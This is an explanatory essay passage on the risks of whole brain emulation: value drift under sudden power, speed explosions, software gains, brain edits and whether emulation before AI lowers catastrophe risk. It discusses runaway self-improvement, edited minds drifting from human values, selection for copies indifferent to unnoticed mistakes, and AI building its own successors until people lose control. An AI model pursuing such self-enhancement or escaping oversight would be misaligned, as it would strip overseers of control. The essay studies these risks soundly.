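Even a well-chosen person might fail, if the computer engineer Wei Dai's argument in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) is right. Machine-learning systems often work well on cases like those they learned from and badly on unfamiliar ones, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be different. Those values developed among people of similar strength who lived at the same speed and could challenge them. Dai argued that if AI gave people great power very quickly or put them in very strange situations, their moral development might not keep up, and they might get essentially random answers when they applied their values.

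Dai was writing about people with powerful AI assistants, but the argument applies at least as well to emulations. A decent woman with firm views about lying to a friend may have none about whether to delete a copy of herself that disagrees with her, or about what she owes to people who will take a month to notice what she has done. She would have to extend her old principles to these new cases, and two equally decent people might reach opposite conclusions.

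The comparison with machine learning is only an analogy. People have coped with large changes, such as moving from villages to cities, partly by arguing about them and copying those who managed well. But that took generations, and a fast emulation might have to adapt before anyone else had faced the same problem.

Gradual exposure would give her some of that time. The builders could run an emulation at human speed for a year, then double the speed for each subjective year that followed. Ten doublings would bring her to a speed-up of about 1,000, and the programme would take two years outside. The final year would last less than nine hours outside, so the supervisors would have to pause her between stages to study what had changed. They could also add copies, money or control over machinery one step at a time. Each step would show fairly well how she handled the latest change, but it would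 be an imperfect guide to how she would handle the next. Bendahan's second experiment suggests this, because leaders who had changed little when they gained followers became much more selfish when the larger payout became available.

Running other emulations at her speed would address the worry about loneliness. The first human societies were small bands, so a few dozen emulations might be enough. But running more people on the same computers means running each of them more slowly. An operator who could run one person at five times human speed could instead run roughly five people at human speed. The companions should be emulations of different people, since copies of one person would tend to share her moral mistakes.

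In *Three AI Safety Related Ideas*, also from 2018, Dai suggested that an emulated person could be safer than an actual human if she lived in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, with other people for company and protection from manipulation. Keeping her there would greatly limit how her owners could use her. She could think and give advice, but direct control of a company or an army would expose her to the pressures the environment is meant to keep out.

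## Growth models and enhancement studies: could emulations improve themselves without limit

An emulated person who stays sane and has good company might still become dangerous if her abilities kept growing. She or her owners could increase them by running her on faster computers, editing her brain, or having her design artificial minds that are not copies of anyone. Any of these could lead to runaway enhancement. How far it went would depend on what slowed each new improvement, and the danger would depend partly on whether she still wanted the same things afterwards.

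### Faster computers

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described how growth in computer speed might accelerate itself. For example, a team of emulated engineers might need 18 months of their own time to produce chips that are twice as fast. Once they move to the new chips, they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months of outside time, the one after that four and a half, and so on. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... never exceeds 36 months, so the engineers would finish infinitely many doublings within three years. This is impossible, so the pattern must break down before then.

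Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, calls this a speed explosion and expects it to continue only until it hits a bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the computers. Suppose that 30 per cent of the first 18 months, or 5.4 months, is physical work that takes the same time however fast the engineers think. No doubling can then take less than 5.4 months, so speed cannot grow without limit in a finite time.

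Ideas might also get harder to find. If each doubling requires 50 per cent more thought than the one before, the doubling times still shrink, but more slowly, and their sum rises to 72 months. If each requires twice as much thought, the extra difficulty cancels the engineers' extra speed, and every doubling takes 18 months.

| Doubling | All the work speeds up | 30 per cent is physical work | Each doubling needs 50 per cent more thought |
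|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Second | 9 months | 11.7 months | 13.5 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 8.6 months | 10.1 months |
| Tenth | 1 day | 5.4 months | 1.4 months |
| First ten together | 36 months | 79 months | 68 months |

Even with the physical work, the engineers would be about 1,000 times faster after six and a half years, compared with 15 years if every doubling took 18 months. But the difficulty probably would not stay constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress has required ever more research effort. The physical work may also meet local opposition, which they report ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

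Better hardware might not make an emulation think much faster. Sotala notes that computers have recently improved mostly by doing more things at once. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, n processors make the whole program 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster. With 95 per cent of the work in parallel, 1,000 processors make it less than 20 times faster. Sotala suggests that the spare power might instead give a mind something like a larger working memory, but builders would have to edit the brain to use it.

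### Better software

Software can improve without a new factory. Sotala cites a test problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

*Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, a 2008 blog post, applied this possibility to emulation. According to a later summary of the post, a project could start an intelligence explosion by emulating its own engineers once the emulations ran faster than humans. The post also quotes Robin Hanson, who expected engineers to find "several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains" easily at first, but further gains to quickly become hard to find. Even one thousandfold gain would reduce the chips needed for one emulation from 20,000 to 20, and the cost from $40,000 an hour to $40.

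Cunningham and colleagues describe similar bursts in AI research, which they call growth spurts. A spurt ends when software reaches its maximum efficiency, so software that already runs at 50 per cent of that maximum can at most double in speed. A spurt also ends if AI improves one part of a system until another part, which it can't improve, takes up most of the computing time.

Cunningham and colleagues also worked out when AI research would speed up without more people, chips or other outside help. In recent years, the efficiency of AI algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has required about a doubling of effort. Each doubling of efficiency also raises AI capability by about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The feedback sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain makes AI useful enough to roughly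 double research effort again. They estimate that this requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

The economists estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers at all. Engineers at Anthropic later said that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. On this estimate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms would raise research effort by only about half. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own and probably too high, but the benefit of each point also seems to be rising, which an average does not show. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they could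 not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

If the researchers were emulations, doubling the efficiency of the emulation software would let twice as many of them run on the same chips. But research also needs computing time for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training AI models, and they treat an input's share of spending as a measure of its contribution. On that basis, twice as many researchers would raise research effort by only about 26 per cent. The feedback from better software to more research would come close to sustaining itself only if research consisted almost entirely of thinking. This comparison is only a guide, because nobody knows whether emulation software would improve with effort as AI algorithms have.

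### Why evolution has not already made the change

More or faster copies of an emulated person would still be copies of the same person. Making that person more intelligent requires changing the brain, and *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) offers a test for such changes. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should explain why people have not already evolved it. If there is no good explanation, the change probably has a hidden drawback.

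Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of explanation for why evolution has not already given people a desirable trait. Conditions may have changed since people evolved. People may want the trait even though it does not help them survive or have children. Or evolution may have had no way of producing it, as with silicon chips in the brain.

Many of the limits on the human brain pass this test easily. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, and in newborn babies it uses about 60 per cent. A larger brain would have been hard to feed when food was scarce, and a baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal. An emulated brain needs electricity instead of food, and the birth canal doesn't limit its size.

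But even with the reason for a limit removed, engineers would still need to learn how to use the extra room. Among humans, brain size correlates with cognitive ability at about 0.33, so it accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in ability between people. A child's brain forms its connections as it grows, but engineers who added neurons to an adult brain would have to work out how to connect them. An emulation with 10 per cent more neurons would also need roughly 10 per cent more chips.

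Attention may be easier to improve. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that people are easily distracted partly because their ancestors had to notice predators and enemies. An emulation in a simulated office could safely notice less. It is less clear that emulations could do without sleep. An owner might want to abolish it, because an emulation that worked 24 hours a day instead of 16 would do 50% more work. But saving energy is only one of the reasons people sleep, and scientists understand the others poorly, so an emulation without sleep might lose something that nobody had thought to measure.

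The test also gives some support to edits that would make emulations kinder. Bostrom and Sandberg consider an imaginary drug that increases compassion. Evolution may have limited compassion because a very compassionate person would spare enemies who later returned to fight. Such mercy was a disadvantage for the individual, but most people today would welcome the effect of greater compassion on society. However, an owner who wanted a ruthless emulation could use the same knowledge to reduce the emulation's compassion.

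Passing the test removes one reason to doubt a change, but the change can still fail for other reasons. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, a later version of the argument, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) warn that attempts to enhance complex, poorly understood systems often fail or backfire.

### Stimulants on hard problems

Drugs are the closest thing to brain edits that researchers can test on healthy people. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave 40 people aged 18 to 35 three stimulants that students and employees use to work better: methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil. Each person took each drug once and a placebo once, at least a week apart, and neither participants nor staff knew which was which.

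The participants then solved knapsack puzzles, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Picking the items with the most value for their weight solves easy puzzles, but in harder ones this can leave spare capacity that is too small for any remaining item, so the solver has to search systematically. The researchers chose the task because many everyday problems, such as planning a delivery route, are difficult in the same way.

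People solved about half the puzzles, and the drugs did not reliably change that proportion. But the drugs slightly lowered the value of the knapsacks people submitted. People on methylphenidate spent about 29 seconds longer on each puzzle and moved six more items in or out of the knapsack. With dextroamphetamine, the increases were about 19 seconds and seven moves. Modafinil had smaller effects on both, and these could have been due to chance. All three drugs reduced the average value gained with each move, by about as much as a clearly harder puzzle would have.

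The drugs seem to have made people more persistent but less systematic. People who gained more than average with each move on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa. Builders of emulations would probably copy very able people, so an edit that helped an average volunteer could make an emulated engineer worse.

Forty people is a small sample, and a single dose can't show what happens after months of use. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, a review, also finds no general benefit from such drugs. It cites a combined analysis of trials in which methylphenidate improved memory somewhat but did not significantly improve attention or the ability to plan and control one's actions. These results are weak evidence about precise edits, since a drug spreads through the whole brain while an editor could change one group of cells. But they do show how easily a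 tester could miss the harm. Someone who counted only solved puzzles would have seen no reliable difference, and might have taken the participants' effort as a good sign.

### Tangled code and many copies

Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that changing one part has unexpected effects on others. No selection pressure favoured a brain whose parts engineers could improve separately. At a workshop summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called emulation a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and expected an engineered design to work better.

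But people can improve things they don't understand by trying many variations. Salamon points out that evolution worked this way, and that emulation would make the process much faster. In an example from Bostrom and Sandberg, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 230,000 years to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. An operator who found a useful edit could give it to every new copy the same day. Sotala imagines an emulation making thousands or even millions of copies of itself, each with a different modification, testing them thoroughly and deleting those that show no improvement.

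Copying spreads a good edit quickly, but someone has to find it first. At $40,000 an hour per copy, testing 1,000 edited copies for a subjective 40-hour working week at five times human speed would cost $320 million. A week is too short to reveal a fault that builds up slowly, and testing the same copies for a subjective year would cost about $70 billion. If running costs fell a thousandfold, that year would cost $70 million, which many companies could afford. Tangled code is therefore a strong obstacle to self-improvement in the first emulations, but it would weaken as running costs fell.

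Edits that work separately may also fail together. Twenty edits make 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, far too many to test for a year each. Operators could add one edit at a time and test the result before adding the next. This would be safer, but it would remove much of the speed that makes runaway self-improvement frightening.

The choice of test also matters. Suppose operators keep whichever copies finish the most work. Some edits would raise the score by making the emulation smarter, and others by making her care less about her colleagues or about mistakes nobody would notice. So the operators might unintentionally select for indifference.

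### Whether her values would survive

The commenter who called people "crazy" doubted that anyone could make an emulation more intelligent without changing what the emulation cared about. This is plausible because ability and motivation are not separate in the brain. The stimulants in the knapsack trial, for example, changed both how long people worked and how they searched. But nobody has measured how much a given gain in intelligence would change a person's values.

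Some changes in values would be welcome. If an enhanced emulation stopped disliking foreigners because she understood them better, her earlier self might approve. An edit that simply weakened her loyalty to everyone would be different. Sotala describes a harder case, in which an emulation removes her distress about dead friends by giving herself the delusion that they are still alive. She would then see nothing wrong and have no wish to reverse the edit.

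One precaution would be to keep an unedited copy of the emulation and have her compare each new version with herself, because small changes add up. As a crude illustration, if each edit preserved 99 per cent of what the emulation cared about, a hundred edits would preserve only about 37 per cent, although every version would find the next one almost identical to herself. But the original might not understand a much more capable successor well enough to judge her. Sotala mentions that a mind might instead prove mathematically that a change would not alter its goals. Nobody could do this for an emulated brain without first finding where and how it stores its goals.

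Unchecked competition of the kind Bostrom described can also change a population's values even if no individual's values change. Suppose one group of emulations spends 5 per cent of its resources on music and friendship, and therefore grows 5 per cent more slowly than a group that spends everything on growth. If the second group starts as 1 per cent of the population, it would take more than 3,000 years to reach half in an economy growing at 3 per cent a year. It would take about 15 years if the economy doubled every month, as some models of an emulation economy imply. A government could miss a change that fast, though it would have plenty of time to respond to the slower one.

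Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and later two organisations concerned with threats to humanity's survival, worried at the workshop about very capable emulations that aren't quite human. Wiley reports that he suggested an emulation might gain an advantage by giving up part of her humanity, so emulation could set off a runaway in a way that other AI would not. Editing and competition would both push in this direction.

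Such a half-human mind might be more dangerous than either a faithful copy or a carefully designed AI. She would still have the voice and memories of someone people trusted, but they could no longer use their experience of human behaviour to predict hers. No one would have designed her goals to be safe, either. Salamon, who generally favours emulation, warns that edited brains can "become inhuman fast".

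### Whether two transitions are riskier than one

An unedited emulation might still design a different kind of mind and so begin Bostrom's second transition. Because emulated researchers could do this faster than human ones, Salamon expects a world with emulations to develop general AI unless its inhabitants somehow stop the research for good.

A world that develops emulation first faces the danger from emulations and then the danger from AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that building AI directly carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and that emulation carries a 5 per cent risk of its own. Developing emulation first is then safer only if it lowers the later risk from AI to below about 16 per cent. If emulation carries a 10 per cent risk, it has to lower the risk from AI to below about 11 per cent, which means nearly halving it. If emulation is as risky as building AI directly, developing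 it first cannot be safer, even if it removes the later risk from AI entirely.

Salamon thinks developing emulation first would probably improve the odds. Because emulations would resemble people, governments could prepare laws and safeguards for them in advance. Emulated people might take a longer view, since they could expect to live for centuries and would already have seen technology transform their lives. They might also find it easier to coordinate, which would make a reckless race to build AI less likely.

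Speed alone would not have this effect. If a safe design needs 30 years of research and an unsafe one needs 20, emulated researchers working five times as fast would finish them in six and four years, and the unsafe one would still arrive first. They would help only if they did more of the safety work first or persuaded everyone to wait. A project that controlled all the emulations could insist on this, but competing projects would each have a reason to use their fastest researchers to get ahead.

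### If AI arrives first

General AI seems likely to arrive before human emulation. In that case, people would face the risk from AI without help from emulated researchers, and emulation could only add its own risk later. That added risk might be small, because reliable AI could check the brain models and watch for misuse if AI development had gone well, and emulation would hardly matter if it had gone badly.

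AI systems are already taking over some of the work that the argument gives to emulated engineers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of decisions about AI research in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might raise the risk of people losing control. Values could drift along such a chain of AI systems, as they might when a brain is edited, but there would be no human original to compare the systems with.

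Tallinn doubted that emulation could help people keep up with AI, and remarked that little could have helped horses compete with cars. Unlike a horse, an emulation can move to a faster machine, but it still has to reproduce a brain, while AI designers can use whatever method works. Sotala collected estimates of the computing power that a mind would need. Among the figures judged most likely, the lowest for an emulation was 10,000 times the highest for a designed AI. The estimates are old and largely guesswork, but if the gap is even close to that large, an emulation would be an expensive way to get work done.

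Salamon mentions an order of events in which emulation could still help. A limited, partly controlled AI would first help people build emulations, and the emulated people would then work on more advanced AI. This requires an AI good enough at neuroscience to finish the brain model but not yet able to design its own successor. Cunningham and colleagues expect the opposite in the near term, with AI more likely to accelerate in fields where computers can check results quickly, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier ones. Growing cells and working out the brain's learning rules are slow laboratory work, while designing a better AI is largely programming.
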